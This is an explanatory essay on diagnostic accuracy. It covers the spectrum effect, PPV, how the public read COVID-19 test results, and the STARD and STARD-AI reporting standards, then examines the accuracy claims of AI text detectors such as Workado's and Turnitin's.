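The spectrum effect is a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity caused by a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. In a 1978 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ransohoff and Feinstein tried to explain why many promising diagnostic tests had turned out to be useless in practice. They argued that researchers often tried out a test on too narrow a range of patients, such as people with advanced disease and people who were plainly healthy. One of their examples was a blood test for a protein linked to bowel cancer, which lost its early promise when doctors used it on a wider range of patients.

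Because of the spectrum effect, a test's accuracy often changes with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) simulates a population in which the average level of a measured substance falls while the test's threshold stays fixed. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each by up to 30%. A test developed on hospital patients would therefore usually miss a larger share of cases in general practice, but raise false alarms for a smaller share of people without the disease. Leeflang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 23 published meta-analyses in 2013. They found that specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but found no consistent trend in sensitivity.

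Liverpool fits the simulated pattern well, with the fewest infections, the lowest sensitivity and the fewest apparent false positives. Manchester doesn't fit, because the virus was about as common among its participants as at the regional test sites, but sensitivity was 20 points lower. Prevalence is therefore only a rough guide to the mix of cases, and other things, such as how well people take the swab, can matter as much. The differences in false positives could also come from infections that PCR misses. Where the virus is common, more of the people who test negative by PCR would be infected, and lateral flow tests that correctly detect those infections would look like false positives.

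*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable", and mentions only in brackets that they can vary with prevalence in practice. In an epidemic they often vary, because who takes a test and how much virus they carry change along with prevalence.

The PPV of a lateral flow test depends less on which sensitivity estimate is used than on which specificity estimate is used. At the May 2021 infection rate, the PPV is 44% with Liverpool's sensitivity and 59% with that of the regional test sites. The choice of sensitivity estimate makes a bigger practical difference to people with negative results when infections are common. In late December 2021, a person picked at random had a 1 in 15 chance of having the virus. After a negative test, the chance was about 1 in 34 using the regional sites' sensitivity and about 1 in 22 using Liverpool's.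 Most people who had heard that the test was highly accurate would expect a negative result to lower the risk much more than this.

### What people made of the official wording

Most people never saw these figures. They got a short message or looked at an official website. In *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?* (Recchia, Schneider and Freeman, 2021), 1,744 UK adults, who matched the population in age and sex, read about a man called John who felt ill. A doctor put his chance of having COVID-19 at 50-50 based on symptoms alone. Half of the participants then read that John's PCR test was positive, and half that it was negative.

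The researchers also randomly divided participants into five groups. One group read nothing more. Three groups read explanations from official websites in the UK, the US or New Zealand, without knowing where they came from. The fifth read the UK text with added warnings about false results. The original UK text included the sentence "A positive result means you had coronavirus when the test was done" and did not mention false positives or false negatives. The US text told people with a negative result that they "probably" did not have the virus when tested. The New Zealand text was much longer and explained that tests work less well in the real world than in the laboratory.

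Participants then estimated the chance that John had the virus. Their average estimate was 73% after a positive result and 38% after a negative one, and the wording made no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues compared these estimates with an existing tool for interpreting COVID-19 tests, which gave about 93% and 24%, so people trusted both results less than they should have. About a quarter of all participants gave an answer close to 50%, which people often do in surveys when they don't know.

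The averages do not show how many people were completely certain. In the UK group, 19.8% of people answered exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 11.8% of those who read nothing more and 5.8% of the New Zealand group. Complete certainty after a positive PCR result does little harm because false positives are rare, but it is more dangerous after a negative result because John might stop isolating.

Participants also said how far they agreed that John should now isolate. After a negative result, 17.4% of the UK group disagreed completely, compared with 11.0% of those given no extra text, 8.9% of those given the modified UK text, 5.1% for the US text and 3.8% for the New Zealand text. Only the New Zealand group did significantly better than the group given no extra text. The UK text told people who felt unwell to stay at home, but only as the last of several conditions in a list, and many participants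 evidently missed it or gave it little weight.

The difference between the UK group and the group given no text was not statistically significant on this question. The trial therefore shows that the UK text made people more certain, but not that it made them more careless than having no text. The scenario was also unusual, because few people who took a test in 2020 had a 50% chance of having the virus. Recchia and colleagues did not test a lower probability or use the short text messages that most people received with their results.

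Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues tested messages of that length in *Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results* (2022). In March 2021 they asked 1,200 UK adults to imagine a negative lateral flow result and measured how many understood that they might still be infectious.

| Message | Understood the remaining risk |
|---|---|
| "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | 54% |
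| The same, plus the official sentence that they were likely not infectious | 71% |
| The same, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% |
| The same, plus a picture showing the remaining risk | 91% |

The single extra sentence raised understanding by 18 percentage points, and the picture added very little. Half of the participants also read a reminder to keep following the guidelines. The reminder did not affect how likely they said they were to take precautions, but the average was already 6.4 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. Participants were also stating their intentions about an imaginary test during national restrictions, so the study did not measure what people did after real negative results.

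The name of a test can change how people interpret its results. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, described a test for past infection to 1,204 UK adults, calling it either an "Immunity" test or an "Antibody" test. Although all of them read that no test is 100% effective and that a positive result meant a lower risk of catching the virus, 19.1% of the "Immunity" group concluded that a positive result would mean they had no risk, compared with 9.8% of the "Antibody" group. When the same people gave their risk as a number from 0 to 100, only 5% of the whole sample chose zero, so estimates of how common this belief is depend on how researchers ask about it.

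### Candour and ease of reading

The New Zealand text gave participants the most realistic impression of the test, but they rated it significantly harder to understand than the other three. They also trusted the result slightly less after reading it than after the UK text, though this effect was barely significant and had not appeared in the pilot study. A health service might reasonably worry that a long explanation will put people off, or that people who hear too much about errors will ignore a positive result.

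I think these worries justify keeping the message short, but not leaving out the uncertainty. Participants rated the US text the easiest to read, and few dismissed isolation after reading it, although we can't tell from the trial whether the word "probably" was the reason. Batteux and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because their messages differed by only one sentence. Neither trial gives evidence that people need a full account of sensitivity and specificity to understand that a negative result leaves some risk.

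A short verbal warning still doesn't tell people how large the risk is, and the right warning depends on the infection rate. Recchia and colleagues' participants trusted positive results more than negative ones. That was right for John, and it would have been right in late December 2021, when 99.2% of positives and 96.6% of negatives were correct. It would have been wrong in May 2021, when only 55.5% of positives but nearly all negatives were correct. A message that month warning only about negatives would have focused on the wrong result.

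Companies selling COVID-19 tests rarely gave customers either figure. Taylor-Phillips, Berhane and colleagues (2020), in *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests*, examined 41 tests sold on 27 websites in May 2020. The sellers gave a sensitivity or specificity for 27 of the tests, but a PPV for only five. One website advertised "99.9% reliability" without explaining what that meant.

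The researchers suggested a better text, which begins with the figures that 92 in 100 people who test positive have COVID-19 and more than 99 in 100 who test negative do not. It then gives the details in natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 have the virus, and 98 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, 8 also test positive. A reader can check the 92 from these counts, but the opening sentences don't mention that it is correct only where one person in ten has the virus. If one in a hundred had it, only about 55 in 100 positive results would be correct, and the seller would have to change the first number in the text.

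## STARD and STARD-AI: what diagnostic accuracy studies must report

The suggested text for sellers of COVID-19 tests includes the counts behind its figures, so a reader can check them. Many published studies of medical tests omit such details. If researchers don't report who took the test or how they determined the right answer, readers can't judge whether the study's sensitivity figure would hold elsewhere. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a list of what every such study should report. More than 200 medical journals have adopted it.

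The current version of STARD has 30 items. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) point out in *STARD 2015* that many authors failed to describe where and how they recruited participants, so readers could not allow for variation in sensitivity and specificity between settings. According to Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, the project team surveyed 85 researchers, editors and others for the revision, a smaller committee settled the wording in Amsterdam, and 32 people tried out the draft. STARD has no legal force, so authors follow it only if a journal requires it or they choose to.

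### The items that matter most

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain the reason for every item and give a published example of each. Authors must first state the test's intended use, because it determines which errors matter. For example, a rule for deciding which patients with knee injuries need an X-ray must miss very few fractures, but it can still be useful if it sends some patients without fractures for an X-ray. For a test that confirms a disease, specificity may matter much more.

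Authors also report how they selected participants. Some studies recruit everyone who arrives with certain symptoms, while others compare known patients with people known not to have the disease. The second design can inflate accuracy in the way Ransohoff and Feinstein described, and it lets the researchers set the base rate. In one study, researchers approached nine comparison patients for each patient with the gut infection *C. difficile*, so about a tenth of the participants would have it, however common it was on the wards. A PPV from that study would be a poor estimate of the PPV among ordinary patients.

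Because of the spectrum effect, a test's accuracy also depends on the mix of severe and mild cases. Cohen and colleagues cite exercise tests for heart disease that detected 39% of patients with one diseased artery, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three.

Authors explain why they chose the reference standard and say whether the people applying it had seen the result of the test under study. If they had, the result may have swayed them, which would make the accuracy figures too high. Authors also report the time between the test and the reference standard. In one example the gap averaged 38 days and reached 107, long enough for some conditions to change.

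Authors must say whether they fixed the threshold for a positive result in advance. Researchers who try many thresholds and keep the best-performing one will probably overstate the test's accuracy, especially in small studies. One team used a threshold of 50 ng/ml for a bowel cancer test because the Dutch screening programme was expected to use it, so the choice did not depend on their own results.

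A flow diagram shows how many people entered the study, dropped out or never had the reference standard. In a study of another bowel cancer test, 229 of the 360 people invited (64%) finished. In up to 26% of accuracy studies, some participants never have the reference standard, often because it is invasive.

The two-by-two table lets readers recalculate a study's accuracy figures. In a study of 64 people with suspected appendicitis, 33 of the 34 who had it felt pain when travelling over speed bumps, but so did 21 of the 30 who did not. The sensitivity is 97%, the specificity 30% and the PPV 61%. More than half of these people had appendicitis. If only one in ten had it, the same error rates would give a PPV of 13%, which readers could not work out from the 61% alone. The counts also show how uncertain the figures are, with 95% intervals of about 85% to over 99% for the sensitivity and about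 17% to 48% for the specificity. STARD requires studies to report such intervals.

In some studies, up to 40% of test results are inconclusive, and STARD requires authors to explain how they handled them. Suppose a tool gives no clear result for 20 of 100 true cases and flags 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% if the 20 are left out and 72% if they are counted as misses. Missing results raise the same problem.

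Finally, authors discuss the study's limitations, including the likely direction and size of any bias. One team explained that 41 eligible patients never had the reference standard, and that excluding them probably made a bowel scan's sensitivity look slightly too high.

### Marking a published claim

STARD for Abstracts, published in 2017, is a list of 11 items for abstracts to report. It can be used to assess a short claim about MRI scans for pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), which Cohen and colleagues quote as a good example of reporting confidence intervals. CT scans had found fibrosis in 46 patients. MRI had a sensitivity of 89% (interval 77% to 96%), a specificity of 91% (76% to 98%), a PPV of 93% and an NPV of 86%, and the claim also includes intervals for the PPV and NPV.

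| Item | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names a measure of accuracy | Yes | Gives four |
| Study objectives | No | Readers have to infer them |
| Prospective or retrospective | No | |
| Eligibility and setting | No | |
| How participants were sampled | No | |
| Test and reference standard | Partly | Names MRI and CT, but not what counted as fibrosis |
| Numbers with and without the condition | Partly | Gives only the 46 with it |
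| Estimates with their precision | Yes | |
| General interpretation | No | |
| Implications and intended use | No | |
| Registration | No | |

The claim fully meets two of the 11 items. It is one sentence from a longer paper that may well cover the rest, but a company could easily quote that sentence alone.

The missing number can be worked out from the four percentages. They fit 41 true positives, 5 false negatives, 3 false positives and 30 to 32 true negatives, so about 57% of the participants had fibrosis. In a group where one person in ten had fibrosis, the PPV would fall from 93% to about 52%. The abstract list also has no separate item for the threshold, so an abstract could meet all 11 items without stating the threshold.

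### What STARD-AI adds

STARD 2015 was not designed for tools that learn from data. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, extends it to cover them. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for this work. The team reviewed the literature, surveyed 80 experts and held a focus group with patients and members of the public. A larger panel then rated each proposed item, and items that at least 75% of the panel called important or very important went forward to a final meeting. More than 240 people took part in the panel and the final meeting.

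The finished STARD-AI checklist has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified. *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing* (Agha, 2026), a planned audit of software that detects AI-written text, includes a checklist that divides these into 14 new items and 4 modified ones. The most important additions are these.

| Subject | What authors have to report |
|---|---|
| Workflow and users | How the tool fits into an existing or new workflow, who will use it and what expertise they need |
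| Origin of the data | Whether the data came from routine care, the study itself or an open repository, and who labelled them |
| Devices and software | The equipment that captured the data, software versions and how the team prepared the data |
| Data splits | How many cases the team used for training, validation, testing and external evaluation, and who was in each set |
| Representativeness | Whether the condition is distributed in the data as one would expect among intended users' patients, and how any external data differ |
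| Groups | Any analysis of errors, and any assessment of bias and fairness |
| Later checking | Whether data and code are available, and whether outputs are stored so that others can audit them |

The data splits matter because a model can score well on cases it learned from and badly on new ones. Researchers also use the word "validation" in different ways, so stating the size and role of each set lets a reader tell what a figure measures.

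STARD-AI comes closest to addressing base rates in its item on representativeness. If a test set has a much higher proportion of true cases than routine use would, as in the RARE25 contest, authors must disclose the difference, but no item requires them to calculate the PPV at the lower rate.

Some of the additions require less than they seem to. Authors have to describe fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a team that never compared its model's errors across ethnic groups can still comply. The software item covers the programs used to build the tool, but doesn't clearly cover the version of the model itself, which a provider may replace several times a year. Authors must name the users and the workflow, but no item requires them to measure how accurate people are when they use the tool. In the experiments on AI advice described earlier, people using a tool could be far less accurate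 than the tool alone.

A team that built a model to analyse sound published a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. They gave page references for most of the 48 entries but left nine blank, including sample size, error and bias analysis, registration, commercial interests, and the availability of data and code. Some of this information, such as funding, may appear elsewhere in their paper. Publishing the completed form helps readers see which items to check.

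### Related standards and tools

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a similar checklist for prediction models, may be a better fit for models that give each person a probability, such as ADNEX. It has 27 items, covers both traditional statistical models and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version.

Reporting standards cover what authors disclose, but a fully reported study can still be badly designed, so reviewers use separate tools to judge the risk of bias. For accuracy studies they use QUADAS. *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* used the second version to rate each study it reviewed on patient selection, the test, the reference standard and the flow of data. Guidance on a third version, *QUADAS-3 explanation and elaboration*, came out in February 2026. PROBAST+AI is the equivalent for prediction models.

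### How well authors comply

The original STARD list improved reporting only slightly, by an average of 1.4 items per study according to Bossuyt and colleagues. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items on the 2015 list, and only five cited STARD in their methods.

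Requiring STARD seems to improve reporting. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 articles published in *Radiology* in 2015 with 27 published in 2019, when the journal required STARD. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that explained how participants were sampled rose from 56% to 93%. The comparison covers only two years of one journal, so other changes over that time may explain part of the rise.

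McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, checked 51 AI abstracts from two 2019 conferences against the 11-item list. The abstracts met 5.8 items on average, and none met more than nine. Only eight gave a measure of precision with their estimates, 28 gave the numbers of participants with and without the condition, and none gave a registration number. The abstracts used 30 performance measures, most often overall accuracy, which appeared in 30 abstracts. Only 10 gave sensitivity. Many authors may not have known about the checklist, since neither conference had adopted it.

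Reviews of full papers on AI have found similar gaps. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) found that none of 91 studies fully met TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* found that 13 studies of a lung disease reported 54.3% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average. Fairness assessments and differences between training and evaluation data were among the poorly reported items. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviewed 27 studies of software that looks for swelling of the optic nerve, and only three had formally collected data on ethnicity.

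Public documents about products on sale contain even less. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries for 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 24.0% of the summaries gave a sensitivity, 6.2% a PPV and 4.5% the demographic make-up of the people tested. Some of the devices are scanners or measuring software, for which a sensitivity may not make sense, so the first two figures probably overstate the problem, but that is a weaker excuse for leaving out demographics.

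Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had a bias assessment, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had summaries with complete sensitivity and specificity figures, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity.

It is too early to say whether STARD-AI will improve reporting, and authors' own statements that they followed it will be a poor guide. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis* reports following STARD-AI, but it cites a web page consulted in January 2022, more than three years before the final checklist appeared.

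### From one study to a model in use

A STARD report describes one study, done at particular places and dates. Even a complete report on the lateral flow tests of November 2020 could not have shown how far infections would fall by May 2021.

No item in STARD 2015 or STARD-AI requires anyone to measure accuracy again after release or to revise a published figure. The recruitment dates at least show how old a figure is, and stored outputs make a later check possible. TRIPOD+AI covers updates that researchers make to a model during a study, but not changes that a provider makes afterwards. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that AI may outpace STARD-AI unless the checklist's developers revise it regularly, and *AI in Healthcare*, a summary of 26 reporting guidelines, calls for guidelines that change with the technology. But newer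 checklists would not make anyone update an old accuracy figure. It would be unreasonable to expect researchers to keep a published figure current, because they may have no access to the model once it is on sale, though the provider does.

No item calls for a version for lay readers either. The required abstract helps researchers and doctors decide whether to read on. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* describes its purpose as checking that articles "can be understood and used by everyone", but an article could meet all 30 items and still confuse most patients. Authors may also choose their own measures of accuracy, so a paper can comply if it reports sensitivity and specificity but not PPV. A doctor could still calculate the study's PPV from the two-by-two table.

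Most of STARD-AI applies outside medicine. In the checklist for *AUDIT-AI*, Agha's audit of text detectors, the reference standard is who or what wrote each text, and the thresholds are fixed in advance at 25%, 50% and 75%. A few items, such as disease severity, do not apply. For the five commercial detectors, Agha could not complete the item on how the tool was developed, because the vendors do not disclose it. An outside auditor can count a detector's errors on a chosen set of texts but must rely on the vendor to learn whether similar texts were in the training data.

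## AI text detectors and the "98 percent accurate" claim

A text detector is software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a passage. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The number came from a real test, but on a kind of writing that few of its customers would have submitted. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about how well the detector worked.

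### The Workado case

Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers, at $49 a month for unlimited use. Until June 2024 it advertised that the tool could tell with 98% accuracy (98.3% in some places) whether a text came from a person or from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. The company also said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. A customer would reasonably have expected it to classify 98 of every 100 texts they pasted in correctly.

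According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model or tested it on the text its users typically submitted. It used a free model made by students in Norway for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reports that the model classified 98.2% of such abstracts correctly, almost exactly the 98 percent Workado advertised. The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text.

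| The students' results | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| Sensitivity (AI-written texts flagged) | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| False positive rate (human texts flagged) | about 3% | about 4% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes each test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, and that both published figures for non-academic text came from the same test. On those assumptions, the model recognised human writing almost as well as before but missed nearly half of the AI-written texts. In an evenly split set, about 93% of the texts it flagged would still have been AI-written, but so would a third of the texts it passed as human. A customer whose text came back green, meaning that it did not read as AI-written, had much more reason to doubt the result than one whose text came back red.

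In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC itself blurred this distinction by calling 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53% is the sensitivity, and a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. The complaint includes a narrower, correct claim that the tool gave the right answer about half the time for marketers who used it only to check AI-written copy.

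The gap is an example of distribution shift, mostly in the mix of cases. Abstracts are formal and much alike, while marketing copy varies widely. Workado also promised to detect text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used only ChatGPT. A different base rate can't explain the drop in sensitivity, so Bayes' rule could not have corrected the figure. Workado needed to test the detector again on the kind of writing its customers would check.

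Broader training could have helped, but it reduced performance on abstracts. The students trained another version on introductions to Wikipedia articles as well as abstracts. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 99.7% on the Wikipedia texts but only 82.9% on abstracts, compared with 98.2% for the specialised version.

### What the FTC ordered

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make a claim about how well a detector works only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The FTC defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it every time it repeats the claim. A test that was adequate one year may therefore not support the same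 claim a few years later.

Workado also has to keep records of its tests, including the data, the proportions of human and AI-written text, the confusion matrices and its reasons for thinking the test suited the expected uses. It must keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, such as customer complaints. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and tell them it has stopped making the 98% claim, but the required wording gives no corrected figure. One advocacy group asked the FTC to make Workado publish its detector's effectiveness on its website, and two asked for independent testing. The FTC declined because it thought requiring Workado to have evidence for any claim was enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence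 online. The final order omits this duty, although one clause still refers to it, so customers have no right to see what supports a future claim.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* reports that the company's representative could not be reached for comment.

### A percentage on a teacher's screen

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". Most people would take this to mean a 98% probability that AI wrote the essay. The figure could instead be a model's score rescaled to look like a percentage, a ranking against a reference collection, or the share of sentences that look AI-written.

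Turnitin, which about 16,000 institutions use, reports the share of a text's sentences that its model flags as AI-written. According to its white paper (Turnitin, 2024), the model scores overlapping passages of a few hundred words, averages the scores for each sentence, and counts the sentences above a threshold. A result of 98% means that nearly all the sentences crossed the threshold. A teacher who read a result of 30% as "probably not AI" would be mistaken, because it means that about 30% of the sentences crossed it. Workado, by contrast, presented its score to users as a probability.

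A score can be a real probability only if it accounts for the base rate. Schnell gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate.

| Per 10,000 essays | 1% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 495 | 250 |
| PPV | 16% | 95% |

If a company calibrates a detector on an even mix of human-written and AI-written texts, the detector's estimates of the probability that a text is AI-written will be too high in a class where few students use AI.

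OpenAI's detector had much higher error rates. The AI Downside's *Can AI Detectors Tell If You Used AI?* (2026) reports that the detector caught 26% of AI-written text and flagged 9% of human text, and that OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. If a tenth of essays were AI-written, about three quarters of the essays it flagged would have been written by humans.

Schnell also argues that sensitivity and specificity mean little until the tester defines "AI-written". In the Norwegian students' data, ChatGPT had generated the whole abstract. Students might instead take an outline from a chatbot and write every sentence themselves, or write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar. Error rates measured on wholly generated text don't cover these cases. Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct, because the teacher may have allowed AI use.

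### Turnitin's false positive rate

Before its launch in April 2023, Turnitin said that its detector identified 97% of writing by ChatGPT and GPT-3, with a false positive rate below 1%. The 97% is a sensitivity, but the Times Higher Education headline *Turnitin announces AI detector with '97 per cent accuracy'* presented it as overall accuracy. Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is." That is a claim about a third measure, PPV, which a low false positive rate doesn't establish on its own. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* quotes the company as saying that it flagged text only when it was "98 percent sure", based on data from its own laboratory.

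Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that its detector was giving different results in real use than in the laboratory. It ran 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common when the tool detected less than 20% AI writing, when the text was short, and in the first and last few sentences. It put an asterisk beside scores below 20%, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it treated opening and closing sentences. It also limited its claim of a false positive rate below 1% to documents in which it detected more than 20% AI writing. Teachers had told Turnitin that they did not want it to hide low scores. But it did so in July 2024, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*.

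The white paper gives a more precise figure. The detector released in December 2023 wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 student papers from before 2019, compared with 0.70% for its predecessor. Old papers are an unusually sound reference standard because no student could have used ChatGPT in 2018. But the test can't show that the rate is the same for today's students, who may use grammar software or have picked up phrases from chatbots.

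Turnitin has published two very different sentence-level false positive rates. Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, put the rate at around 4% and explained it as the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a person, which is one minus the PPV. The white paper's rate of 0.33% is the share of human-written sentences that the tool highlights, which is what "false positive rate" normally means. A teacher comparing the two could easily think that the tool had become twelve times better.

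By 14 May 2023, Turnitin had processed 38.5 million submissions and flagged 9.6% of them as more than 20% AI-written. If the first detector's later published rates (a sensitivity of 89.8% and a false positive rate of 0.70%) applied in use, about a tenth of the submissions were AI-written and 93% of the flags were right. The tool would still have flagged roughly 240,000 human-written papers in about six weeks. If the false positive rate in use was 5%, about half of the flags were wrong. The estimate of PPV therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate, which Turnitin measured on old papers.

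Universities have mostly looked at the number of false flags. Vanderbilt calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022, and it switched the detector off in August 2023. Washington State University, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), estimated almost 1,500 among nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and cancelled its contract in February 2026. Both figures are estimates based on a 1% rate, not counts of wrongly flagged students, and they would be about half as large at Turnitin's 2024 rate. Washington State's hearing boards provide more direct evidence. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases they heard ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

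Turnitin replies that it supplies information and leaves the decision to teachers. It advises them to use a score to start a conversation and warns against making it the sole basis for action against a student. The advice is sound, but the phrase "we're very sure" gave teachers a reason to ignore it.

### Writers working in a second language

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. A tool with a rate of 0.5% could wrongly flag 5% of the human-written essays by a tenth of the students and none by the rest.

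The best-known evidence of such a difference is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The likely cause was that some early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard each next word is for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary.

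Turnitin responded that the essays were all shorter than 150 words and that the study had not included its detector, which would not have scored texts that short. It then tested its detector on three public collections of writing. For texts of at least 300 words, the difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. For shorter texts, the difference was larger and the false positive rate was well above 1%.

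The white paper reports false positive rates for the newer detector of 0.86% for non-native writers and 0.87% for native writers, in a set of about 9,000 documents. Turnitin tested its own product, and most of the non-native texts were short exercises closer to school essays than university work. Both rates are higher than the 0.51% it reports for student papers from before 2019, so the false positive rate depends on which documents are tested, even when it is nearly the same for native and non-native writers.

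Schnell also cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. Schnell says the two studies need not conflict, because they tested different detectors on different writing. The 61.3% should not be quoted as the error rate of a current product, but the later results don't show that products nobody has tested for this bias are free of it.

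The more recent evidence is thinner. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a blog post by the founder of an education technology company, still starts from the 91 essays. *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that a review published in October found serious problems with accuracy and urged universities to look for other evidence before accusing anyone. Agha's planned audit of five commercial detectors, described in the last section, focuses on non-native writers but has not produced results yet.

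### How new chatbots make old figures wrong

Developers train a detector on text from particular language models. When students start using a new model, only the AI-written essays change. The reported false positive rate can therefore stay correct while the reported sensitivity becomes badly out of date.

Turnitin trained its first detector mostly on text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The detector caught 89.8% of AI-written documents in Turnitin's standard test set, but only 39.7% of 7,610 documents by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the detector's launch. Turnitin's replacement detector caught 76.8% of the GPT-4 documents. If a tenth of essays are AI-written, a fall in the detection rate from 89.8% to 39.7% raises the share of unflagged essays that are AI-written from about 1% to about 6%. New models are not always harder to detect, since the first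 detector caught 99.4% of documents by Meta's Llama 2. The effect of a new model on the detection rate is hard to predict without a test.

Companies can retrain their detectors, but Schnell shows that there is a limit to what retraining can achieve. Suppose that half of all texts are human-written, and that an ideal detector knows exactly how likely each possible text is to come from a person or from AI. Its best strategy is to choose the likelier source every time, and it will still be wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the text. Its error rate is

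lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Longer texts can contain more evidence, which fits Turnitin's decision to raise its minimum length. But if language models come to write more like people, TV falls, and further training of the detector cannot recover the lost accuracy.

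In its release notes, Turnitin says that the October 2025 and February 2026 updates to its main model each improve sensitivity "while maintaining a low false positive rate", but it gives no figure for either measure. The newest language models in the 2024 white paper's results are GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro 1.0, but Schnell was using GPT-5.6 Pro by September 2026. Turnitin does not rescore old reports unless someone resubmits the work. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) therefore warned that scores might change between a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it.

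### What an honest product page would say

Workado could have written an honest description from results that were already public:

> This detector was trained on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. It was right about 98 times in 100 on similar abstracts, but it flagged only 53 of every 100 AI-written texts of other kinds. So an unflagged text is weak evidence that a person wrote it. We have not tested the detector on marketing copy, or on text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The score is not the probability that AI wrote your text.

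This would have sold fewer subscriptions than "98% accurate", but a customer could have used it to decide whether the tool suited their work.

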